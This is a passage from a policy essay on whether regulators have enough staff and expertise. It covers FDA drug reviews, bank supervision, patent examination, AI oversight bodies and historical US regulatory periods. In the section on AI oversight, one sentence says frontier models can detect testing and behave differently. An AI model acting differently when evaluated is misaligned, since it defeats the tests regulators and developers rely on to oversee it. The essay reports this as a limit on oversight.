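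Another problem is that difficult drugs take longer to review, so some would reach the deadline and later cause trouble even if nobody had hurried. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) partly addressed this by studying a longer period and statistically matching similar drugs. They again found that approvals bunched before deadlines and that the bunched approvals had more safety problems, including withdrawals, warnings and alerts. Records of advisory committee meetings suggested that this happens because deadlines cut short the last weeks of review, when reviewers settle a drug's label and the plan for managing its risks.

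The deadlines probably did some harm, but they may still have been a good idea, because faster approval also gets good drugs to sick people sooner. *Assessing Impacts of PDUFA on FDA Drug Approval Times*, a working paper on the fee programme, points out that the benefits and drawbacks of speed are very hard to measure.

In the 1980s, American savings institutions took deposits and lent mainly for houses. In 1983 the federal office that supervised them in Texas and four nearby states moved from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas, and only 11 of its 48 supervisory staff went along. The office had to hire and train replacements while the industry was growing quickly, and it examined institutions much less often.

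John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche, economists at the Federal Reserve, studied the move in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021). The reason for the move was unrelated to the condition of the institutions the office supervised, so the loss of staff was close to random. They compared savings institutions in the district with those elsewhere, before and after the move. The institutions that lost their supervisors took more risk, growing faster and putting more money into risky property lending.

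Texas also had an oil boom and bust and permissive state rules in those years, and comparisons with other regions can only partly account for these. The office lost more than three quarters of its supervisory staff at once, far more than in most budget cuts, so the study shows what happens when supervision nearly disappears. Losing a tenth of the staff would not necessarily do about a seventh as much damage, since a good manager would drop the least useful examinations first.

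**Patents.** Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman studied individual officials in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017). Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office get an average of about 19 hours to read an application, search for earlier inventions and write a decision. The office cuts this time with each promotion because it expects experienced examiners to work faster. An examiner at the top grade gets about half as much time as one near the bottom.

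Frakes and Wasserman used data on more than a million applications to follow individual patent examiners through their promotions. After a promotion, examiners searched less thoroughly and granted more patents, and the extra patents were of below-average quality. Because the study compares each examiner with his or her own earlier record, differences in talent can't explain the result. Promotion brings other changes, including more freedom to decide without a superior's signature, but the same pattern appeared at successive promotions, so having less time per application is the most likely cause.

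Patent examiners must find a reason to refuse an application, so those who run out of time tend to grant it. At the FDA, the company must prove that its drug works, so before the review deadlines a shortage of reviewers mostly caused delay. Stablecoin licensing is closer to the patent system because an application is approved automatically if the regulator is late. The design of a review process for AI models or gene therapies therefore affects whether a staff shortage causes delays or bad approvals.

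### The FDA at the end of 2026

The FDA has fewer employees now than when most of this research took place. In March 2025, the health department announced that it would cut about 3,500 of the agency's roughly 19,000 jobs. Other employees retired early or left. Crosscheck's *Did Trump Cut Funding to the FDA?* (2026) puts the loss from layoffs at nearly 20 percent. Crosscheck is a little-known fact-checking site, but its figure is close to the official plan's cut of about 18 percent.

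The department said the layoffs would spare drug reviewers and inspectors. But reviewers depend on colleagues who schedule meetings, track deadlines and run the computer systems, and if those colleagues leave, reviewers end up doing their work. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* that the FDA had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026. It was rebuilding its drug and biologics divisions, and drug developers were finding the agency harder to deal with. Nathan Downing, an attorney Bilodeau quotes, didn't expect the shortage to end soon.

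The earlier queueing formula gives some idea of how much losing staff matters. Suppose an office that can finish ten files a year loses a fifth of its staff, and with them a fifth of its capacity.

| Files arriving per year | Average time before | Average time after |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 months | 6 months |
| 7 | 4 months | 12 months |
| 8 | 6 months | No limit: the backlog keeps growing |

An office with plenty of slack can absorb the loss, but one already at 80 percent utilisation will have to drop files, hurry them or let them pile up. The FDA's fee agreements discourage backlogs, so the main danger there is hurried reviews. As before, these figures are long-run averages for a made-up office.

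Money doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to rebuilding. Congress blocked most of the proposed budget cuts, according to Crosscheck, and an agency advertising a thousand jobs can presumably pay for many of them. But people are reluctant to join an employer that has recently fired thousands of staff. In October 2026 some FDA staff feared that a new performance assessment would lead to more layoffs, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*, a weekly digest from a professional society for regulatory specialists. Former heads of the agency were still criticising the previous year's firings.

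The FDA has lost more expertise than its headcount shows, because experienced people left. Peter Marks, who had run the centre responsible for vaccines and gene therapies since 2016, resigned under pressure in March 2025. The agency put the head of its gene therapy office on leave that June, and another head left a year later. Marty Makary resigned as commissioner in 2026, and his nominated successor, Heidi Overton, was still waiting for Senate confirmation in November. The FDA did publish its gene-editing guidance, so it has kept at least enough absorptive capacity to produce a document that built on years of earlier work.

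### The bodies that oversee AI

Governments have had much less time to build expertise in AI. Their specialist AI bodies are far smaller than the FDA or even the OCC, which had roughly 3,500 employees in 2024.

| Body | Size in 2024–25 | Main job |
|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | A few dozen people; up to $10 million from Congress in its first year | Tests models by agreement with developers |
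| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff; about £66 million a year | Tests models by agreement and does safety research |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 people, only some of them working on model safety | Supervises developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act |
| National authorities under the AI Act | Varies by country | Supervise high-risk systems |

CAISI is part of NIST and was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, while the Trump administration was shrinking the federal workforce. The British institute has had steadier funding and has grown faster, but it also relies on developers for access to their models.

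Pay is a serious problem for all of them. Most American federal salaries could not exceed $195,200 in 2025, when Anthropic advertised many research engineering jobs at more than $300,000 plus shares. Britain responded to the gap by adding a special allowance for technical talent to ordinary civil service pay. The institute's advertisements in 2025 offered between about £65,000 and £145,000, with the allowance making up over half of the pay for the most senior people. This is still well below what the leading companies pay, but it has been enough to attract some researchers who care about the work or want to see many companies' models.

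The European countries have a harder task because each of the 27 needs its own experts. The AI Act requires every national authority to have enough permanent staff with in-depth knowledge of AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and product safety. A small country may struggle to find one person for each of these. The Act also expects countries to run regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under official supervision before selling them. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, points out that officials must therefore help innovators and guide them through the law, then supervise them and punish violations. She counts 19 member states, about 70 percent, that already run sandboxes for financial technology. A lack of technical expertise, staff and money may explain why some of the others don't.

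Lawmakers wrote most of the AI Act before the wide use of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human supervision. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that overseeing agents takes deep technical expertise and expensive institutions, which governments are struggling to provide. Agents also blur the line between a model, which the AI Office supervises, and a product built on it, which a national authority may supervise. Self-driving cars caused a similar problem by combining driver and vehicle.

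The staffing studies probably don't apply to frontier AI without adjustment. They concern jobs that agencies already knew how to do, such as examining a loan portfolio or searching for earlier inventions, so extra hours produced better work. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, notes that the FDA had authorised over 1,250 medical devices with AI by early 2025, about three quarters of them in radiology. Most of these devices do one narrow task, and reviewers can still judge how well they do it. Frontier models can detect that they are being tested and behave differently, and even a regulator with full access to a model's internals can't be sure how it will behave after the test. More staff would help with running tests and reading developers' reports, but no method yet exists for resolving that uncertainty, so agencies can't hire experts in it. Rost cautions that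 his six cases can't separate the effect of more capable systems from that of weaker institutions.

### Do fields take staff from one another?

The studies of drug reviews, savings institutions and patents all compare how the same agency, or similar agencies, perform with more or less staff or time. They give good reason to think that shortages make an agency's decisions slower or worse. None of them shows that growth in one field damages the regulation of another, which is the claim that matters most when AI, biotechnology and finance change together.

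Alexander Bolton, Rachel Augustine Potter and Sharece Thrower studied the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews major rules, in *Organizational Capacity, Regulatory Review, and the Limits of Political Control* (2016). The office had about 90 staff in the early 1980s and about half as many three decades later. Using data on more than 20,000 reviews, they found that reviews took longer when the office had too few people for its workload.

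This is direct evidence about a shared stage of review, and it fits the queueing argument that more work from one field delays the others. But the study wasn't designed to measure this effect, and staffing and workload changed along with presidents, who also changed how strictly the office reviewed rules. The question matters more than when the study appeared, because the office now also reviews independent agencies' rules.

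There is clearer evidence that banks sharing a supervisor draw its attention away from one another. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) uses records of how Federal Reserve supervisors spent their time. The largest banks in each Fed district got more attention than their size and risk would justify, so a medium-sized bank could get many hours in a district of small banks and few in a district with several very large ones. The banks that got more attention held less risky loans, did better in downturns and grew just as fast as similar banks that got less. Having bigger neighbours therefore seems to reduce a bank's supervision even when the bank itself hasn't changed. These banks were all in one field, however, and an agency can't reassign a bank examiner to review gene therapies.

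Some specialists could move between fields, and every agency wants them.

| Specialist | AI | Biotechnology | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning engineer | Testing frontier models | Judging AI medical devices and AI-designed drugs | Checking banks' credit and fraud models |
| Cryptographer or security engineer | Protecting models from theft and testing their hacking skills | Securing devices and patient data | Protecting payments and digital tokens |
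| Statistician | Designing tests that give reliable results | Designing and judging drug trials | Testing models of bank losses |
| Economist or administrative lawyer | Estimating costs and writing rules that survive in court | The same | The same |

The expertise in the first two rows is the scarcest. In The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI's Frontier*, John Nay and Troy Paredes urge agencies of all kinds to hire computer scientists, physicists, software engineers, AI researchers and cryptographers. Both work for Norm Ai, an AI company, and want regulation that speeds up the use of AI, but people who want stricter rules usually ask for the same specialists. The CFTC would need them to police crypto markets, but it is competing for them with a much smaller budget than the banks and exchanges it regulates.

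Agencies compete for technical staff mainly with companies. If the FDA hires a machine-learning engineer, she probably comes from a company or a university, and the OCC is no worse off. Three agencies that each want ten engineers need thirty from a labour market of many thousands. Growth in AI hurts the other two fields mostly by raising the salaries engineers can get elsewhere, which would affect an agency even if no other regulator were hiring. Better pay would then solve much of the problem without anyone having to decide which field has the stronger claim.

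Government cryptographers are an exception. Few people know advanced mathematics, hold a security clearance and understand how governments protect their secrets, and training one takes years. The British bank supervisors who relied on the NCSC's judgment in December couldn't have hired their own cryptographers in time at any salary.

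## What earlier periods of overlapping change show

One crude way to test whether new work in one field harms the regulation of another is to look at past periods when several industries changed at once and Congress responded with new regulators. Four useful American examples are 1906 to 1938, 1966 to 1980, 1986 to 2000 and 2008 to 2016. The main questions for each are what changed at once, what Congress passed, what agencies then delivered and which stage failed.

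### 1906 to 1938: telephones at a railway commission

Between 1906 and 1938, national food and drug companies, telephones, radio, air travel and a mass market in shares became part of ordinary American life. Congress passed a food and drug law in 1906, radio laws in 1912 and 1927 and an aviation law in 1926. It created the Federal Reserve in 1913 and wrote securities laws in 1933 and 1934. In 1938 it set up a new aviation authority and began requiring companies to provide evidence that a drug was safe before selling it.

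The laws were spread over thirty years and mostly went to separate agencies, so Congress seldom had to handle several together. The busiest period was the New Deal, when other legislation probably delayed the 1938 drug law. The bill first appeared in 1933, but President Roosevelt's economic programme took priority, and drug companies also fought it. It passed only after a poisonous liquid medicine killed about a hundred people in 1937.

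The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) is a better test, because it had to regulate two industries with one staff. Congress created it in 1887 to regulate railways, and in 1910 also gave it telephone, telegraph and cable companies. The 1910 bill was originally about court appeals against ICC decisions. Members of Congress added telephones during floor debate, without hearings, according to *The Competitive Years*, a history of the early telephone industry. Over the next 24 years the ICC dealt with four telephone rate cases, eight telegraph rate cases and two cable rate cases, according to Herring and Gross's *Telecommunications* (1936). It never set up a telephone bureau, and spread the work among offices that dealt mainly with railways.

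Telephone cases did not pile up at the ICC, which suggests that railways had not crowded them out. In the Senate Committee on Interstate Commerce's *Federal Communications Commission* (1934), the record of a March hearing, ICC commissioner Frank McManamy calls the telephone and telegraph work "rather light". The ICC had received 285 applications to merge companies and decided 284 of them, and the other had been withdrawn. These decisions can't have been very demanding, since the online *History of Computer Communications* reports that the ICC approved 271 of 274 telephone acquisitions between 1921 and 1934.

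Regulators then judged whether a company's rates were fair by estimating the value of its property and the return it earned on that property. The ICC had valued the railways and was working through the telegraph companies, but it had not valued a single telephone company. McManamy blamed Congress for not providing the money despite repeated requests. Budget cuts had left the ICC so few telegraph staff that Postal, one of the two big telegraph companies, had to wait while they finished valuing the other, Western Union. A congressional report from the same period, quoted in History of Computer Communications' *The FCC and AT&T Regulation*, described federal telephone regulation as "nominal" and also attributed this to a lack of funds.

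Even a well-funded ICC would have been a weak telephone regulator, because it lacked authority as well as money. It could regulate only calls between states, which brought in 9.9 percent of revenue at AT&T's Bell System. State commissions handled the rest. Herring and Gross also list powers that the ICC lacked. For example, it couldn't suspend a new rate while it investigated, and it had no say over connections between companies.

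Between 1913 and 1935, AT&T's long-distance division earned an average of 10.9 percent a year on its investment, while the Bell companies that ran local service earned 6.7 percent. There may have been a good reason for the gap, but the ICC never opened a general investigation that could have found it. It mostly waited for complaints, and few subscribers could have known whether they were overpaying for interstate calls. The ICC's workload therefore looked light partly because complaints didn't bring in the work that the agency had to start itself. An overstretched agency can drop that kind of work without creating a backlog.

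Radio regulation failed for a different reason, the loss of legal authority. The Secretary of Commerce licensed stations under a 1912 law. In July 1926 the Attorney General concluded that this law gave the Secretary no authority to restrict a station's frequency, power or hours, or to refuse a licence, and federal control became ineffective, as the FCC's *Third Annual Report of the Federal Communications Commission* (1937) recounts. The department still had the same staff and expertise, but broadcasters picked their own frequencies and interfered with one another's signals. Both chambers of Congress had already passed radio bills, but they adjourned for the summer without agreeing on a single text, and the new Radio Act didn't become law until February 1927.

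In 1934 Congress merged the regulation of radio and telephones in the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The FCC started with 121 employees in Washington and 112 in the field. Radio licensing took up much more of its time than telephones did, but by June 1937 it had completed nearly two years of hearings and fact-finding on the telephone industry, something the Interstate Commerce Commission had never attempted. The FCC had a separate telephone division, a commissioner with telephone experience and a mandate from Congress to investigate, and these probably mattered more than the size of its staff.

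The investigation changed little. A proposed report in 1938 recommended that the FCC directly regulate the prices of Western Electric, AT&T's equipment maker. AT&T issued a public rebuttal and lobbied the other commissioners. The final report of June 1939 dropped the more controversial points, and no law followed.

### 1966 to 1980: new regulators for almost everything

The closest match to today's overlap is the late 1960s and the 1970s, when nuclear power, synthetic chemicals, implanted medical devices and financial futures all grew quickly and scientists learned to splice genes.

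| Year | Field | What Congress created |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Cars | Federal safety standards and, soon afterwards, a safety agency |
| 1970 | Air pollution | Clean Air Act, for the new EPA to enforce |
| 1970 | Workplaces | Occupational Safety and Health Administration |
| 1972 | Water pollution | Clean Water Act, also for the EPA |
| 1972 | Consumer products | Consumer Product Safety Commission |
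| 1974 | Futures trading | Commodity Futures Trading Commission |
| 1974 | Nuclear power | Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| 1976 | Medical devices | Approval of high-risk devices by the FDA |
| 1976 | Chemicals | Toxic Substances Control Act, also for the EPA |

President Nixon established the EPA himself by reorganising existing offices, which saved Congress one more statute.

The burst of environmental laws followed a shift in attention rather than a sudden worsening of the country's air and water, which fits Jones and Baumgartner's theory of policy bursts. Agreement between the parties also made the laws easier to pass. Manheim (2020), in *Transformation of Congressional Lawmaking by the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970*, emphasises that the parties weren't polarised over the environment in the early 1970s, and the Senate passed its clean air bill 73 to 0.

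Congress also saved time by leaving hard choices to agencies. In this period it gave agencies broad powers with few standards for using them, according to Shapiro and Glicksman (1988) in *Congress, the Supreme Court, and the Quiet Revolution in Administrative Law*. Lawmakers can agree on a vague statute fairly quickly, but the agency then has to settle whatever they left open.

The chemicals law took longer. The White House proposed one in 1971, and President Ford signed it in October 1976 (Congressional Research Service, 2013). The House and Senate disagreed about how closely the government should screen new chemicals before companies made them. Congress wasn't short of floor time, since it passed several of the other laws in the table during those five years.

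### Late rules and five chemicals

The EPA grew from about 4,000 employees in 1970 to about 13,000 in 1980, but it still fell behind. The best counts of its missed deadlines cover later laws. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the EPA and other bodies missed 35 of the 62 deadlines that a 1986 hazardous waste law set for September 1988 or earlier, 30 of them by a month or more. In 1995 GAO reported that the EPA admitted missing over 60 percent of the deadlines in the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act.

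Yeatman (2014), writing for a free-market advocacy group, found that the EPA was late with 196 of 200 actions required under three clean air programmes between 1993 and 2013, by an average of 2,072 days, or more than five and a half years. GAO (2005) is more favourable, finding that the EPA had by then completed almost everything the 1990 amendments required, though much of it late. The two findings are compatible, since the agency finished nearly all of its work but left companies and the public waiting years for some of it.

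Yeatman thinks the EPA has far more duties with deadlines than it has resources to meet, and he blames Congress for assigning work without funding it. The law professor Richard Lazarus gives a more political explanation in *The Tragedy of Distrust in the Implementation of Federal Environmental Law*. He argues that Congress distrusted the EPA and oversaw it so aggressively that it interfered with the agency's work. The agency's policies then failed, which produced more distrust. Both explanations can be true, since deadlines are one of the tools a distrustful Congress uses, and each one adds to the agency's workload.

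Better management could recover only a little of the lost time. In 1994 the EPA began sorting its clean air rules by how much internal review they needed, and put over half on a "fast track". Officials expected this to save three months per rule.

Capacity explains much less of the record on chemicals. The Congressional Research Service (2009) reports that the EPA had listed roughly 82,000 chemicals made in or imported into the United States at some time since 1976, and had used the 1976 law to restrict five of them. That comparison is a bit unfair, since many listed chemicals are harmless or no longer in use, but GAO had already counted five in 1994, so the total didn't change for fifteen years.

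The main obstacle was the law. The EPA had to show with substantial evidence that a chemical posed an "unreasonable risk", which meant that the benefits of a restriction outweighed its costs. EPA officials told GAO that this standard was so high that it generally discouraged them from trying. The agency spent years on a rule to phase out most uses of asbestos, which causes lung cancer, and issued it in 1989. A federal appeals court threw out most of the rule in 1991, finding the evidence insufficient. GAO noted in 2009 that the European Union and a number of other countries had by then largely banned asbestos, with no better evidence that it was dangerous.

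The EPA was short of staff for some of the work. Companies could mark the data they submitted as trade secrets, and the EPA won some challenges to these claims but didn't have enough people to contest most of them. Hiring more people would have made more data public, but the EPA would still have faced the same legal standard.

In 2016 Congress changed that standard. The EPA now judges whether a chemical is dangerous without weighing the costs, and it has deadlines for its reviews. It has since missed most of them, for existing and new chemicals alike, and GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) attributes this partly to poor workforce planning. For the forty years before the change, the main limit on the EPA's ability to restrict chemicals was its legal authority, so a count of its staff in 1990 would have been misleading. The shortage of staff began to matter after 2016.

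### Scientists write the first rules for gene splicing

Scientists and a federal agency developed rules for recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms, without legislation from Congress. In 1974 leading researchers asked their colleagues to pause certain experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that riskier experiments needed stricter containment. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American biomedical research, turned these principles into detailed guidelines by June 1976.

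The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA took sixteen months, while the Toxic Substances Control Act took five years and then needed rules to implement it. People who understood the technology did most of the drafting of the guidelines, so the government didn't have to build up expertise first. Enforcement was also easy, because NIH could withdraw a laboratory's grant.

The guidelines bound only researchers with federal money. Companies could ignore them, though many said they would comply. Members of Congress introduced bills in 1977 and 1978 to cover everyone, but none passed. By then the feared accidents hadn't happened and scientists were lobbying against legislation. NIH relaxed the guidelines several times over the following years as evidence accumulated, which was easy because it could revise them on its own.

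This worked partly because a small community did the research, mostly with public money. Frontier AI companies pay for their own models, so no government grant-maker has comparable influence over them.

### 1986 to 2000: principle or economy?

By the mid-1980s biotechnology companies were ready to sell products, and in the 1990s the internet opened to the public. Banks and companies also traded far more over-the-counter derivatives, which are contracts they make with each other outside any exchange to insure against or bet on price changes. The face value of these contracts was over $90 trillion by 2000.

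The US government mostly decided to do less. In 1986 the White House published the Coordinated Framework, which placed biotechnology products under existing laws and divided oversight of them among the FDA, the EPA and the Department of Agriculture. A 1996 law protected websites from liability for most of what their users post, and made it federal policy to keep the internet "unfettered by Federal or State regulation". A law passed in December 2000 excluded most over-the-counter derivatives from regulation as futures or securities.

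These may have been choices of principle or ways to save effort. The derivatives law looks like a choice of principle. In 1998 Brooksley Born, who chaired the CFTC, asked publicly whether her agency should regulate the contracts, and it was willing to take on the work. The heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the SEC objected because they thought regulation would damage a useful market or push it overseas, and Congress temporarily barred the CFTC from acting. Congress had time to regulate too, since that two-year term was one of its more productive ones. It did save some effort on the debate by attaching the exclusion to a large spending bill.

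The internet provisions were also deliberate. They were part of a telecommunications law that required a huge amount of regulatory work on telephone competition, including one set of rules within six months. The FCC met that deadline with an order several hundred pages long, then spent years defending it in court. Congress was willing to overload an agency when it wanted regulation. In the same law, it also tried to ban indecent material that children might see online, but the Supreme Court struck that part down in 1997.

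The biotechnology decision is harder to classify. Its supporters argued that a product's risk depends on what it is, not how it was made, so existing product laws were the right ones to use. This was a real scientific argument, but it also let a White House that disliked new regulation avoid asking Congress for a statute. Some of the work was only postponed, because agencies then had to fit new organisms into old categories. The FDA reviewed a fast-growing genetically engineered salmon as a "new animal drug" and approved it in 2015, about twenty years after the company first sought approval. Opposition from salmon-state politicians and environmental groups caused some of the delay, but the awkward legal category also contributed.

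### Congress closes its own technology office

In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to study the likely effects of new technologies. Members had complained that they depended on the executive branch for expertise. Representative Chuck Mosher called Congress "constantly outmanned and outgunned", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. Over more than two decades OTA produced around 750 assessments, background papers and other publications. In 1995 the new Republican majority eliminated its funding.

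The American Institute of Physics reported at the time that leaders wanted to cut $200 million from Congress's own $2.4 billion budget, and that OTA cost about $22 million and had 190 employees. Closing the office therefore provided about a tenth of the cut and saved less than one percent of the budget.

Critics had better arguments than cost for closing OTA. Some thought its reports were biased or too slow for the pace of legislation, and Senator Connie Mack, who helped lead the effort to close it, said other congressional agencies or private bodies could do the same work. But the Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet* says political symbolism was by far the main reason, since a Congress that planned to cut everyone else's budget wanted to cut its own first. OTA also had few committed defenders. John Gibbons, who had run it for fourteen years, explained its weakness in *Technology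 Assessment and the Work of Congress*, a 1995 press report: "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one." Even so, several votes on saving it were close.

The promised replacement came slowly. GAO, which was losing staff in those years, produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, fewer than one a year. In 2019 it set up a science and technology office and planned to expand it from 49 analysts to 140. OTA had a legal limit of 143 staff for most of its last decade, so the plan would restore roughly the capacity Congress had given up 24 years earlier.

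OTA's closure can't explain the light treatment of the internet in 1996 or of derivatives in 2000, since the people who made those decisions had plenty of advice and strong opinions. The lack of OTA mattered more later, when members of Congress had to understand technologies on which the parties had no settled view.

### 2008 to 2016: four hundred rules

The 2008 financial crisis ended the light regulation of derivatives. In July 2010 President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act, which brought most of them under regulation, created a consumer finance agency and required nearly 400 new rules. He had signed the Affordable Care Act, a comprehensive health reform, four months earlier.

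The law firm Davis Polk tracked the Dodd-Frank rules, and the table uses its counts as published in ThinkAdvisor's *Dodd-Frank Progress Report on Law's Key Elements* (2012), beSpacific's *Dodd-Frank Progress Report* (2013), and Davis Polk's *Dodd-Frank Four-Year Anniversary Progress Report* (2014) and *Dodd-Frank Progress Report* (2016).

| Date | Deadlines that had passed | Of those, rules finished | All required rules finished |
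|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2011 | 200 | 51 (26%) | – |
| July 2013 | 279 | 107 (38%) | 158 of 398 (40%) |
| July 2014 | 280 | 153 (55%) | 208 of 398 (52%) |
| July 2016 | 271 | 210 (77%) | 274 of 390 (70%) |

Davis Polk must be counting late rules as deadlines "met" once they are final, because the number of missed deadlines fell from 172 to 127 between 2013 and 2014, though only one more deadline passed. The share of rules finished on time therefore can't be higher than the 38 percent of July 2013, and is probably closer to a quarter. Six years after the law passed, regulators hadn't proposed 80 of the 390 rules.

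By mid-2014 the CFTC had finished 50 of its 60 rules, but the SEC had finished only 42 of 95 and the banking regulators 70 of 135, according to Dodd Frank Update's *Dodd-Frank by the numbers*. The CFTC did this with less than a fifth of the SEC's staff. Nearly all of its rules concerned one subject, derivatives, and its chairman, Gary Gensler, made them his priority. Banking regulators often had to agree on a joint text, and five agencies did not finish the rule limiting banks' own trading until December 2013. The SEC lost a lawsuit in 2011 because the court found its economic analysis inadequate, and then had to write longer analyses for other rules. A 2012 law to help small companies raise money gave it more rules to write, with their own deadlines.

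Because the CFTC wrote its new rules quickly, its staff later had to issue many letters promising not to enforce parts of them. Firms couldn't comply in time, or the text didn't fit how the market worked. The agency ended up doing some of the drafting work during revision.

Health reform probably didn't slow the Dodd-Frank rulemaking. The health, labour and tax agencies wrote the health rules, while most of the Dodd-Frank rules came from independent agencies. In those years, independent agencies didn't have to send rules to the White House for review, so their rules didn't compete with the health rules for reviewers' time. Health reform's own problems, including a federal insurance website that barely worked when it opened in October 2013, arose in departments with little part in Dodd-Frank. If Congress passed two such laws today, the White House would review major rules from both.

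The two reforms did have to share the Senate floor, and a third bill may have suffered. A bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions passed the House in June 2009 but never got a Senate vote. Health reform occupied the Senate for much of that autumn, and in January 2010 Democrats lost the sixtieth seat they needed to end debate without Republican help. When Harry Reid, the majority leader, gave up on the climate bill in July 2010, he said it didn't have the votes. Some Democrats from coal states opposed it, so it might have failed in any year. But a lack of floor time can also lead to a lack of votes, because a bill can lose its majority during a six-month wait.

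### Comparing the four periods

| Period | What changed at once | What Congress produced | What agencies delivered | What gave way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1906–38 | Food and drugs, telephones, radio, aviation, share markets | Separate laws over three decades | Telephone mergers decided promptly, hardly any work on rates | Work the ICC had to start itself; legal authority over radio |
| 1966–80 | Chemicals, pollution, nuclear power, devices, futures, gene splicing | A new law or regulator almost every year | Most rules, often years late; five existing chemicals restricted | Rulemaking; for chemicals, the legal standard |
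| 1986–2000 | Biotechnology, the internet, derivatives | Exclusions and light rules | Reviews under older laws | Little at the time; derivatives in 2008 |
| 2008–16 | Derivatives and other new finance, alongside health reform | Two very large laws in four months | 70% of Dodd-Frank rules within six years | Rulemaking |

Congress passed a lot of legislation in three of these periods, and each time most of the delay came afterwards, inside agencies. This is to be expected when a legislature gives each field its own regulator and leaves the details to that regulator. Evidence that work on one field slowed work on another is thin. The clearest instance is the ICC's failure to value telephone companies, which happened inside a single agency with a fixed budget. The EPA's air, water, waste and chemicals programmes also shared one budget, but the deadline counts don't show which programmes lost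 resources to others.

The comparison is also biased, because historians remember 1970 and 2010 for the famous laws Congress passed in those years. A decade in which several technologies changed but every bill failed in Congress would be less likely to be included, so the sample probably makes legislatures look more capable than they are. Four cases from one country are also too few to separate the effect of a heavy load from that of a particular president or court.

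Major regulation has often followed a crisis. The banking panic of 1907 led to the Federal Reserve, the crash of 1929 to federal securities laws, a poisonous medicine in 1937 to the 1938 drug law, and the financial collapse of 2008 to Dodd-Frank. A crisis focuses leaders' attention on one field and often brings a larger budget, which gives the government more bandwidth for that field than usual. AI and biotechnology could develop for years without a comparable shock, so their regulators shouldn't expect the same help.

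Passing laws was also easier in some of these decades, particularly the early 1970s. Senators blocked bills much less often than they do now, even though until 1975 ending debate took two thirds of the senators voting, a higher bar than today's 60 votes. *Environmental Law Without Congress* (Lazarus 2014) describes a Congress that has been largely absent from the field since 1990. Manheim goes too far in writing that gridlock has made it impossible to update environmental laws that are thirty or forty years old, since Congress rewrote the chemicals law in 2016 with large majorities from both parties. But that rewrite came forty years after the original. So the 1970s are a better guide to how agencies cope with many new duties than to whether Congress will assign them.

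## Testing whether capacity is really what binds

Hiring more EPA chemists in 1990 would have done little to restrict dangerous chemicals, because the law was the obstacle. A government needs a way to identify the binding constraint before it spends money on easing the wrong one.

### Tests from development economics

Economists who advise poor countries face a similar problem. In the 1990s they often recommended a long list of reforms, and some countries that carried out many of them still grew slowly. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) argued that governments have too little administrative and political capacity to pursue everything at once and should look for the few constraints that hold growth back most.

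The argument rests on the shadow price of a constraint, which is how much the result improves when the constraint eases by one unit. In the bakery from earlier, room in the oven for one more loaf means one more sale, so the oven's shadow price is one loaf. The mixers have room to spare, so theirs is zero. Easing one constraint can also make others better or worse, so

total gain = λ + side effects

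where λ (lambda) is the shadow price. The side effects can be negative. Fees let the FDA review drugs faster, for example, but at first the agency couldn't spend them on monitoring drugs after approval. Hausmann and his colleagues think it is nearly impossible to work out most side effects in advance. They recommend easing the constraint with the largest λ, because its direct gain is the most likely to outweigh them.

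Nobody can observe a shadow price directly, so economists look for signs of it. Brazil and El Salvador both saved little, and both grew slowly after impressive reforms. If a shortage of savings were the reason, interest rates would be high. In Brazil they were. The overnight rate was more than 30 percent above inflation in 1998, and the country had borrowed abroad almost to the point of bankruptcy. El Salvador had the lowest lending rates of 16 Latin American countries, and when Salvadorans working abroad began sending home much more money, domestic investment didn't rise. So a shortage of savings was holding back Brazil but not El Salvador.

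Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner (2008) turned such comparisons into a general method in *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice*, which they called a "mindbook" because it suggests how to think about the problem and doesn't prescribe steps. Adapted to regulation, the method consists of three tests.

If capacity is the limit, adding more should bring a large response. When the FDA got more reviewers, reviews became faster, which suggests that staff had been a limit there. If an agency gets more staff and nothing changes, something else is the limit.

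Drug companies pay for faster reviews. Congress created vouchers that entitle a company to a faster FDA review, with a target of about six months instead of ten, and AbbVie paid $350 million for one in 2015. The price shows that waiting is expensive, which would be true even at a well-staffed agency. A high price is good evidence of a capacity shortage only if more staff would also shorten the wait.

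If staff time limits an agency, it should finish simple rules and fall behind on complicated ones. Most agencies show this pattern, but complicated rules also tend to need more evidence and provoke more lawsuits, which could delay them even at an agency with enough staff. This test is therefore weak on its own.

In *Constraints to growth*, Valerie Mercer-Blackman described how development banks use the method and found that it seldom yields priorities, because almost any problem looks like a major constraint in some context. *Diagnostics for industrialisation* (2022), an Oxford review, recommends combining it with broader, more forward-looking methods. This makes sense because easing one constraint makes another bind.

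Development economists mostly agree that poor countries should grow faster, but people disagree about whether a regulator should write more rules or bring more cases. Someone who thinks the SEC sued too many crypto companies under President Biden will welcome the later decline. The tests can show what limits the number of rules or cases, but not whether a larger number would be better.

### Four rival explanations

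A shortage of capacity is only one possible reason that regulation is slow or missing. Leaders may not want to regulate, the agency may lack legal authority, too little may be known to write a sensible rule, or the industry may be strong enough to block one. Each explanation predicts something different.

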